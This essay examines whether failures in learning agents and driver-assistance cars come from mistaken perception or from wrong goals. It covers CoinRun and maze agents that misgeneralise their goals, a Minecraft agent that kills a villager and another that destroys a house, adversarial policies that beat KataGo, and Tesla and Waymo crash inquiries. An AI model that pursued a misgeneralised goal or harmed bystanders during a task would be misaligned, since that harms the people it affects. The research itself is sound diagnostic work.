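| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

Every agent completed over 99% of its own training levels, but the agents trained on few levels were competent only on the levels they had practised. One agent trained on 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly towards the end of each level, and its features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. The agent seemed to have memorised how many steps remained.

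The trend is strong, but the scoring was rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. They did not see the number of training levels but could sometimes guess it from the smoothness of the value graph, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. The criteria also favoured agents that relied on relevant objects, and such agents are likely to cope better with new levels, so some link between interpretability and performance was built into the measurement. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

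The researchers also tried to generate images that strongly activate particular features, a technique that produces recognisable patterns in networks trained on photographs. For the CoinRun agent, it produced only shapeless clouds of colour. Training on randomly drawn characters and objects didn't help, although it made the images more varied. The researchers suggested that the game requires little visual skill, because a few pixels are often enough to identify an object. This could also explain the false coin, since a network that relies on a small patch of colour could easily confuse a coin with a yellow-brown curve in the background.

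### Later evidence from CoinRun and Crafter

In 2021, other researchers applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved and the agent ignored it. They found no feature that detected coins independently of their surroundings. Most later work addressed different questions or used different networks.

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward rather than to play the game. Each network received the images before and after a move and had to output 10 if the figure reached the coin and 0 otherwise. Two networks had squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038 on new data, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. But when Filan edited images so that the figure jumped up to a coin above it, the networks predicted average rewards of only 0.15 and 0.3. For pairs of random-noise images, they predicted 7.3 and 40.1.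 Their internal activity also indicated the distance between the figure and the coin only roughly, even when both were visible.

Random levels did not lead to a clear representation of distance, which counts against the "if" half of the diversity hypothesis. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because these networks had a different task and Filan searched for different features. The training levels may also have varied too little in the relevant respect, since the coin was always at the end and learning about a coin overhead would have helped the networks little. The hypothesis can fit almost any result if the level of abstraction is chosen afterwards, and the 2020 researchers listed how to define that level precisely as an open question.

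Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, made saliency maps for five CoinRun agents and reported that an agent rewarded for curiosity came to focus on platform edges and collectable objects. These agents trained on only 10 levels for 1 million steps, so the study doesn't test the earlier findings.

Controlled perturbation is a more direct way to examine a value function. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) applied it to a memoryless agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 moments just before the agent collected its first diamond and compared the value with and without the diamond, and with and without the pickaxe. In 95.61% of cases, the value was highest when both were present. An attribution might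 have shown that diamonds raised the value, but the comparison also showed that this effect depended on having the pickaxe. One weakness of the test is that replacing a diamond with stone adds another useful material to the scene.

The Crafter agent received an exact description of the objects in view instead of pixels, which largely rules out mistakes in recognising them. Even so, 69% of its 10,000 test games ended with the agent entering lava. Naderi and colleagues found that the predicted value was negative just before 72% of these deaths, and that food, water or energy was nearly always low. Losing health carried a penalty, while entering lava ended the game without one. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped entering lava to end the game. To someone watching, the first agent's deaths would look like failures to detect lava.

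## Telling a wrong goal from a mistaken perception, 2019 to 2024

The Crafter agent had probably registered the lava correctly, but it entered because its rewards made dying the better option. An agent can also register a scene correctly and act badly because training has tied its actions to the wrong part of the scene. Researchers analysed this problem in 2019 using the example of a car that learns by copying a human driver.

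### The brake light on the dashboard

In imitation learning, a network is trained on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action in each situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows how this can fail with an example of two networks trained on the same driving recordings. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on. Treating an effect of an action as its cause in this way is called causal confusion.

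A hypothetical example shows why the extra information does harm. Suppose a driver brakes once in a 500-frame recording, for 50 frames, and the brake light turns on and off one frame after the pedal is pressed and released. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it predicts 99.6% of the driver's actions. A network that based its braking on pedestrians would have to judge distances and speeds, and might score lower. But when a network drives by the light rule, the light comes on only if the network has already braked. Since the light is off at the start, the car never brakes.

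This is a policy error. The network may register both the light and the pedestrian correctly. A sharper camera would make the light easier to read but would not correct the error.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the agent's previous action to its input, printed as a number on the screen in the Atari games. In Pong, networks given the number were better at predicting expert moves they hadn't trained on, but scored lower when they played. They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang, Coline Devin and colleagues (2019), in which a network given the car's recent positions predicted the expert better than one without them, but had nearly twice as many collisions when it drove (6.49 against 3.38).

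Recordings alone couldn't reveal the fault, so de Haan and colleagues used interventions. They divided the input X into n parts and trained one network to act with any subset of them. A mask G, a list of ones and zeros, determines which parts the network receives:

action = f(X × G, G).

There are 2ⁿ possible masks. The researchers let the agent act with different masks and favoured those that earned more reward. A mask that kept the previous action let the agent predict the expert's actions well but earned little reward, which revealed the confusion. In Pong, the chosen mask kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

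The alternative was to ask the expert what to do in situations where the choice of mask most affected the agent's action. That worked in the control tasks but not in the Atari games. Both versions work best when each part of the input corresponds to a separate thing in the scene, and the researchers tested them only in simplified settings.

Researchers later found the same fault in other forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with agents that learn to repeat their previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers blame the shift from recorded to actual driving instead of causal confusion. It also notes that no fix for one form has been shown to work on another.

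### The coin that the agent ran past

Agents that learn from rewards can mistake what earned the reward. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the far right. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

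The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent running right often hits the coin by accident, so the score alone can hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of *CoinRun* levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at staying alive. In one replay, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

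To rule out incompetence, researchers can also measure how well the agent achieves the suspected wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in other environments, where agents performed well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the wrong goal on levels where the two goals conflicted.

### Whether the agent still detects the coin

These tests show that the agent can run and jump, but not that it perceives the moved coin. Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, which would be a perception error.

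The value function was tested on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Gradient saliency maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

However, the value function is a poor guide to the agent's actions. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases. The policy had apparently learned "move right", while the value function had learned something closer to "reach the wall". A value function that doesn't respond to coins therefore doesn't prove that the policy ignores them. Nor does it prove that the network fails to detect them, because it may detect a coin and attach no value to it.

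The CoinRun agent from 2020 makes the question harder to settle. Its coin feature worked in ordinary levels, but in levels where the coin had been moved, the agent also ran past it, and the 2021 analysis found no general coin feature there.

One of the 2020 researchers pointed out that this result was weaker than it seemed. The altered levels came from a later version of the game that lacked the painted velocity squares, so the images differed from the training images in more than the coin's position. The analysis also used the altered levels both to choose the features and to measure their effects, so it could have missed a coin feature that was still active but too weak to be chosen. Choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on altered ones would have avoided this problem.

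If the coin feature weakens when the coin is moved, there could be two explanations. The hidden layer might be less active, which would mean the agent is failing to register the coin. Or the same activity might have less effect on the value estimate, which would mean the agent registers the coin but fails to use it. The 2020 researcher thought both were probably involved.

A direct test would take the activity that a coin produces at the end of an ordinary level and copy it to the position of the moved coin. If the agent then went to the coin, the original fault was probably in detection. If it ran past, detecting the coin wasn't enough to make the agent go to it. Copying activity from an empty patch as well would check whether the copying itself disrupted the agent.

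Mini and colleagues ran a similar test on the maze agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the activity of the 11 cheese-tracking channels with activity from another maze. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork between the two routes in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

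The channels therefore carried information about the cheese's position, and the network used it. When the copied activity indicated cheese far from the corner, the agent ignored it, as it often ignored real cheese there. This suggests that the agent had a wrong goal rather than that it failed to detect the cheese, although it did not have a single fixed goal. Predictions based on three distances, including the straight-line distance to the cheese, were 82.4% accurate about whether the agent would reach it, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent pursued different goals in different mazes. A weaker internal signal from distant cheese could also make the outcome depend on distance.

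A wrong goal and a perception error can also occur together. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key, and trained it where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect more than it needed, which suggests a wrong goal. It also sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. It already had those keys, so it had apparently mistaken the inventory display for objects in the maze.

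### A villager mistaken for a tree

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a wrong goal is harder to tell from a mistaken perception. The agent, VPT, plays Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building in a world of blocks. It learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then from rewards in a task that ended with making a diamond pickaxe. It normally starts by going to the nearest tree and punching the trunk to get logs.

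The researchers replaced a tree's trunk with a villager (a computer-controlled character in brown clothes) and left leaves and logs above its head. Invisible blocks kept the villager in place. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT killed the villager, which takes about 20 punches. In ordinary villages it sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but they ran away and it stopped attacking.

Jucys and colleagues write that VPT "mistakenly identifies" the villager as a tree trunk, and they also describe the attack as goal misgeneralisation. Under the definitions used here, the first description makes the attack a perception error, because collecting wood was the right thing to do at that point and the same punches would have been correct if a trunk had been there.

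Some of VPT's other behaviour supports this reading. In one episode it punched the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above. In another it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree, although the inventory was empty. The researchers also visualised activity in an early part of the network and found no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. The visualisation is weak evidence, because they compressed the activity into three colours and later layers might still separate the two.

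Calling VPT's attack on the villager a misclassification is more useful than calling it goal misgeneralisation, because it leads to a testable claim that VPT would not attack a villager it had recognised. The attack could still fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation used by Langosco and colleagues, which concerns only behaviour and requires an agent to act capably and yet appear to pursue a different reward. The attack was organised and persistent, so VPT's goal could be described as "punch brown, upright things under leaves", and training may never have required anything more precise. But the same reasoning would turn many ordinary misclassifications into wrong goals. For example, a car that brakes for a shadow could be said to have the goal of stopping at dark patches.

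Dressing the villager in red or removing the leaves would show which cues trigger the attack, but not whether the cause is a wrong goal or a mistaken perception, because both explanations predict that the attack might stop. A better first test would put the villager in the open, behind the same invisible blocks. If VPT attacked it there just as often, the villager's resemblance to a tree would not be the cause.

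If VPT left that villager alone, experimenters could look for internal activity that distinguishes villagers from trunks in clear view. They could then check whether that activity was missing during the attack and, if so, copy it into the network. If this stopped the attack, the fault was in perception. If the activity was already present, VPT had detected a villager and punched it anyway.

Jucys and colleagues tried a different fix, blocking every attack to which VPT gave a probability below 99%. In a preliminary test, VPT left the villager alone and still chopped a real tree, but later got stuck trying to dig through grass. Like a higher threshold for braking, this made the policy act less readily but did not improve the agent's perception.

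STEVE-1 is a Minecraft agent, built on VPT, that follows written instructions. When told to chop trees, it spent several minutes destroying a house. Village houses in the game are often built partly of logs, so STEVE-1 may have recognised the logs correctly and misapplied the instruction.

### Go programs that see every stone

KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human at the board game Go, receives the exact position of every stone, so its mistakes can't come from faulty sensors. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. They capture an opponent's connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties.

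In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million. But the opponent lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

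KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. To find where the misjudgment arose, the researchers compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one position and broke it in the other. The network's activity in the two positions was fairly similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26.

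A plausible explanation is that the network counts liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. The count stops at the ends of an ordinary chain, but in a ring it can return to its starting point and include the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might then seem to have twelve. This would make a group in danger look safe, but nobody has confirmed that the network works this way.

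KataGo doesn't have a wrong goal, because it predicts whether it will win and that prediction is mistaken. By the rule applied earlier to the humanoid runner beaten by a fallen opponent, this is a policy error, since the program has the true scene and still acts badly. But whether a group can be captured is also a fact about the board, and the network estimates it wrongly. An oracle that listed the groups in danger would probably prevent many of the losses, although one that listed only the stones would change nothing. In this limiting case, whether the error counts as perception or policy depends on how much interpretation the scene description includes.

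KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. This protected it from the original opponent, but not from opponents trained against the new version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and two other defences. The table shows the win rate of an opponent adapted to each program, and includes earlier results from Wang and colleagues.

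| Program and defence | Positions searched per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, newly found attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new opponents | 65,536 | 42% |
| Network rebuilt as a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

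The rows aren't a strict ranking, because the amount of search and the effort spent on the attacks differed. KataGo's network is convolutional, like the CoinRun agent's, and its developer had suggested that this encouraged it to judge groups locally. The last result counts against that explanation, because a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, yet it failed too. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause, since a program that plays only itself may rarely encounter large rings.

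They also found an attack that needs no ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, so the failure is in how it uses that information. The opponent using this attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

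In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer says the program now evaluates the vast majority of the problem positions correctly. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other board features in too many ways for training to cover.

### Which repair follows from which diagnosis

If an agent fails because it doesn't register an object, better sensors or more varied pictures of the object may help. *StopWatch* (2026) describes such failures in a system that searches simulated buildings for a named object. Wrong reports about whether the object was in view caused 43% of its remaining failures, and wrong distances caused another 26%. The system succeeded more often with the kinds of object that its perception model reported more reliably.

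The CoinRun agents had trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end, so more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. The maze agent, by contrast, kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area in training.

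Armstrong and colleagues resolved the ambiguity without giving the agent any rewards on the altered levels. Their algorithm used images from 50 of these levels to generate two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. A person chose the coin, and after further training the agent collected it in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two goals collected it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check. The experiment doesn't show that the original agent detected moved coins, because the further training could have improved its perception as well as its goal.

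Correcting causal confusion may require giving the agent less information, or letting it act and observing the results. Training on more examples helped KataGo against familiar attacks but did not reliably protect it from new ones.

A wrong diagnosis can leave a danger in place. Suppose engineers attribute the villager's death to poor recognition and add thousands of pictures of villagers to the training data. If VPT attacks villagers even when it recognises them, the pictures won't help. Better perception could even make an agent more effective at pursuing a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that wrong goals may be more dangerous than failures of capability, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes. But accidents caused by incompetence can also be fatal, as in Tempe, so the distinction helps engineers choose a repair more than it helps them judge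 how severe the harm could be.

### Whether the division survives in an end-to-end network

Some of these cases suggest that the division between wrong goals and mistaken perceptions is artificial, since an end-to-end network need not have separate parts for describing the scene and choosing an action. A feature that responds only to coins beside an end wall could be a poor coin detector or part of a goal of reaching the wall. The diagnosis might change if the boundary between "perception" and "policy" were drawn one layer earlier or later.

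*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It accepts the division between goals and capabilities as a sensible way to describe behaviour. But teaching an agent to reject impossible targets reduces both kinds of failure, because the agent needs to understand its own abilities to avoid pursuing a bad target.

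Interventions don't require a network to have separate modules. An experimenter can pick a layer and one fact about the scene, such as the position of the cheese, and test whether the layer carries that information and whether changing it changes the action. If the information is missing, the agent has not registered the fact by that layer. If it is present and accurate but the agent acts badly, the fault lies in how later layers use it. The swaps in the maze agent answered both questions for the cheese, even though training had adjusted the whole network together.

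The result applies only to the chosen layer and fact, and the intervention may miss information stored elsewhere. In the maze, swapping in activity from other mazes with the cheese in the same place still changed the preferred move in 11% of cases, so the channels also carried something besides the cheese's position. They weren't the only part of the network that tracked the cheese. Finding no coin signal in one layer therefore can't establish that the agent doesn't perceive coins. But if restoring the signal made the agent turn back, that would be strong evidence that the signal had been too weak.

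## Driving, 2021 to 2026: phantom braking, impaired cameras and hidden pedestrians

Researchers can edit the activity inside an agent's network to find out whether it has registered a coin or a piece of cheese. Only the companies that make the software can do this with cars on public roads, so outsiders depend on complaints, crash reports and the files of two US agencies. The NTSB investigates crashes, as it did in Tempe, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects and can order recalls. The agencies' files describe how a car moved but often leave out what its software had detected.

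### Phantom braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car slows sharply for no visible reason. NHTSA opened an inquiry in February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, NHTSA, 2022). By early May it had received 758, according to its letter to Tesla (NHTSA, 2022).

NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026. By then the inquiry covered 695,000 cars, according to the agency's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had received 25,731. Without duplicates, the total was 25,900, or about one complaint for every 27 cars.

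In a typical complaint, a car travelling at highway speed with a driver-assistance system engaged lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. The system could be adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most capable package, which still requires the driver to supervise. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

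Those figures cover anything from mild to violent braking. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is a gentle deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, while losing 20 mph in one second is 8.9, which exceeds the 7 that Uber's software treated as an emergency. NHTSA does not report how many events were near each extreme.

A rough calculation helps explain why there were no crashes. Suppose a car travelling at 70 mph loses 15 mph over two seconds, and another car is two seconds, or about 63 metres, behind it. The gap shrinks by 6.7 metres while the first car slows, then by 6.7 metres per second until one of the drivers adjusts their speed. The following driver has several seconds to respond. A lorry close behind, as in the earlier example of the false detection, would have much less time.

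### What the cars might have detected

At least three kinds of error could feel the same to a driver and lead to a complaint of phantom braking. The software may have made a spurious detection, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. It may have detected a real vehicle in the next lane but placed it in the car's own lane. Or it may have correctly given an obstacle a low probability, but the planner braked because its threshold was too low.

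In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for information that could have shown whether the detector or the planner caused the slowdowns. The agency requested the "target detected" in each event, along with speeds and decelerations from 148 clips that an earlier investigation had judged to be "false positive slowdowns". That label establishes that the slowdowns were unnecessary, but not what caused them. The closing document reports no answer about targets, so the public record doesn't show what the cars detected, if anything.

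The shadows are only a clue, which Tesla could test by erasing them from its recordings and by oracle substitution. Nassi and colleagues had the advantage of knowing what their phantoms were, because they had projected them themselves.

Removing radar may have contributed to phantom braking. Tesla began switching these cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the change. But Tesla was also changing its software, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of removing radar. Comparing 2021 cars built with and without radar on the same roads would be more informative, but the agency published no such comparison.

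Reports to NHTSA have almost stopped, with 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla issued two software updates in early 2022 that targeted unexpected slowing, and these may have helped. But complaints also rose with publicity, around a related recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage, so their number can't measure how much the braking itself declined.

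NHTSA closed the inquiry because the demonstrated hazard was low. It added that closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

### A case with a known cause

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes a software release of 23 October 2021 that caused false collision warnings and emergency braking. The next day, Tesla's engineers reproduced the fault at will and found its cause. When a car woke from a low-power mode, two of its computer chips could stop communicating, which made the neural networks that processed video run less consistently. The networks could then output negative velocities for other vehicles.

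Tesla doesn't explain how a negative velocity leads to braking, but a hypothetical example shows how it could. A car travels at 30 metres per second, 60 metres behind another car at the same speed. The gap is constant, so there is no danger. If the software estimates the velocity of the car ahead as −5 metres per second, the cars appear to be closing at 35 metres per second and about 1.7 seconds from a collision.

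In this perception error, the software correctly detected a vehicle but mismeasured its properties, so the car could appear to be braking for something that wasn't there. Tesla began sending out corrected software on 25 October, and all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had installed it or a later version by the time of the report.

### Cars that stopped on a freeway

Phantom braking may have played a part in two later crashes, in which other vehicles hit stationary Teslas. On 6 October 2025 a lorry hit a 2020 Model 3 that was standing in a live lane of a Florida interstate, and the car's driver died. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The report gave the car's speed as 0 mph and listed the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", but Tesla had redacted the description of the crash. On 31 October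 a pickup truck hit another stationary 2020 Model 3 in Arizona, and that car's driver-assistance system was also engaged, according to Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*.

Phantom braking could explain both stops, but so could a medical emergency in which the system stopped the car or held it there, as Electrek acknowledges for the Florida crash. Neither car was from the model years covered by NHTSA's closed inquiry, and the cars in that inquiry did not come to a complete stop.

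Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further deaths in November with Autopilot or FSD engaged, again from redacted records. Knowing that the software was engaged does not establish what it detected or whether it caused the crash.

### Failing to see, and failing to notice

A car can also fail to slow down because its cameras have stopped providing useful images. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in poor visibility in October 2024 and upgraded the inquiry on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The conditions included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the death occurred in November 2023, when a Tesla using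 FSD hit a pedestrian.

The car may fail to detect an object because glare has washed it out of the image. Separately, it may fail to detect that the image has become unreliable. Tesla's software includes a component called degradation detection, which is meant to recognise impaired vision and warn the driver in time.

A car can fail at the first task and still behave safely. If it recognises that it can see only 20 metres ahead, it can slow down or ask the driver to take over. If it doesn't recognise this, it can't tell whether an empty list of objects means that the road is empty or that the cameras can't show what is on it. A planner that assumes the road is empty in both cases will hold its speed in fog. Nyberg's incautious planner made a similar mistake at the crest of a hill, although a hill is easier to recognise as an obstruction than a patch of glare is.

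When glare leaves no trace of a vehicle in the image, the failure resembles occlusion, and a better detector working from the same image would not help. The software may still be able to tell from the image whether it is usable, and getting that wrong is a perception error about the car's own field of view. If the software recognises that the image is unusable but keeps its speed, that is a policy error.

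In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driver also received a late warning or none.

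A late alert does little to help a driver who has been relying on the system. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes two seconds to respond travels 60 metres before braking.

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which suggests that it would have made no difference in the other six. This analysis is a weak form of substitution, because it replaces the old component with a better one rather than a perfect one. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

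### The trade-off between false alarms and misses

Suppose a degradation detector judges each minute of driving, and dangerous impairment occurs in one minute out of 10,000. If the detector catches every impairment but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes, 10,000 minutes will produce one justified warning and about 100 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Raising the detector's own threshold makes them more credible but leaves some real impairments undetected.

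In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks about both sides of this trade-off: which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to alert the driver to those it can. The agency also asks about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It doesn't suggest a motive for the change, but requests any tests of its effect on drivers.

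In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real objects. A fix for phantom braking could in principle make a crash in fog more likely. Uber had faced the same trade-off when it suppressed braking for a second to avoid false alarms.

Tesla's answers would help show whether it made such a trade. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including this one. The inquiry was still open in early December 2026.

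### Cameras alone, or cameras with other sensors

Tesla removed the forward radar from its new cars from May 2021 and the short-range ultrasonic sensors from 2022. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), chief executive Elon Musk wrote that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", which made cameras alone safer than cameras with radar. He accepted that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek's writer replied that it did. Tesla engineers had reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

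Musk's argument can be correct for a poor radar and a crude way of combining the sensors. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a vehicle with a typical error of 2 metres, a radar has a typical error of 6 metres, and the errors are independent. The simple average of the two measurements has a typical error of

½ × √(2² + 6²) ≈ 3.2 metres,

which is worse than the camera alone. But software that knows how reliable each sensor is can weight the measurements by the inverse of their squared errors. The camera then gets 90% of the weight and the radar 10%, and the typical error is

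1 / √(1/2² + 1/6²) ≈ 1.9 metres,

slightly better than the camera alone. The poor radar does harm only if the software trusts it too much.

In fog, the camera's error might grow to 20 metres. If the weights are recalculated for fog, the combined camera and radar error is about 5.7 metres. If the car keeps its clear-weather weights, the combined error is about 18 metres, so the radar hardly helps. A second sensor is therefore most useful if the car can detect when its cameras are impaired. Radar can also help with that detection, because a radar return from a vehicle that the camera does not show is a sign that one of them is wrong.

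The case for adding radar and lidar is that they work in some conditions that impair cameras. Radar waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light does, and they aren't affected by sun glare. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness, although thick fog scatters its pulses too. In the additional crashes in the NHTSA inquiry, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and automotive radar was designed to detect vehicles ahead.

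Nevertheless, the nine crashes can't settle the dispute. FSD relied on cameras in all of them, so there is no comparison group with radar, and radar might have failed to prevent some of them. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any comparisons of the system before and after the change in 2021, and for its detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for the records behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers that the document almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects hazards that cameras miss. This is a guess based on the title, although NHTSA describes the document as relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision alone.

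Cameras can support a good deal of driver assistance. In May 2026 the Model Y became the first car to pass NHTSA's new driver-assistance tests (The Next Web, *NHTSA says the Tesla Model Y is the first car to pass*, 2026). The inquiry into poor visibility concerns FSD, a more advanced system. Tesla has claimed that FSD is far safer than human driving, but Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading.

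### The child who ran out in Santa Monica

Extra sensors do not solve occlusion. Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, but none of these can detect a child through a large car.

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving north near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was passing five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

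She came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. If the car had arrived slightly later, she might have got clear. Hard braking gives a pedestrian more time to get clear and also reduces the force of an impact, as in Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash.

NHTSA described the scene differently when it opened its own inquiry five days after the collision. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency reported that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Double-parked cars at a school suggest that passengers may be getting out, whereas a queue at a stop sign could be ordinary traffic. In both accounts, though, the vehicles hid the space she came from, and the time and place made a child more likely than usual.

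When the car hit her, it was travelling well below the 25 mph limit but slightly above the 15 mph limit of a zone that had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The NTSB doesn't give the car's speed inside that zone.

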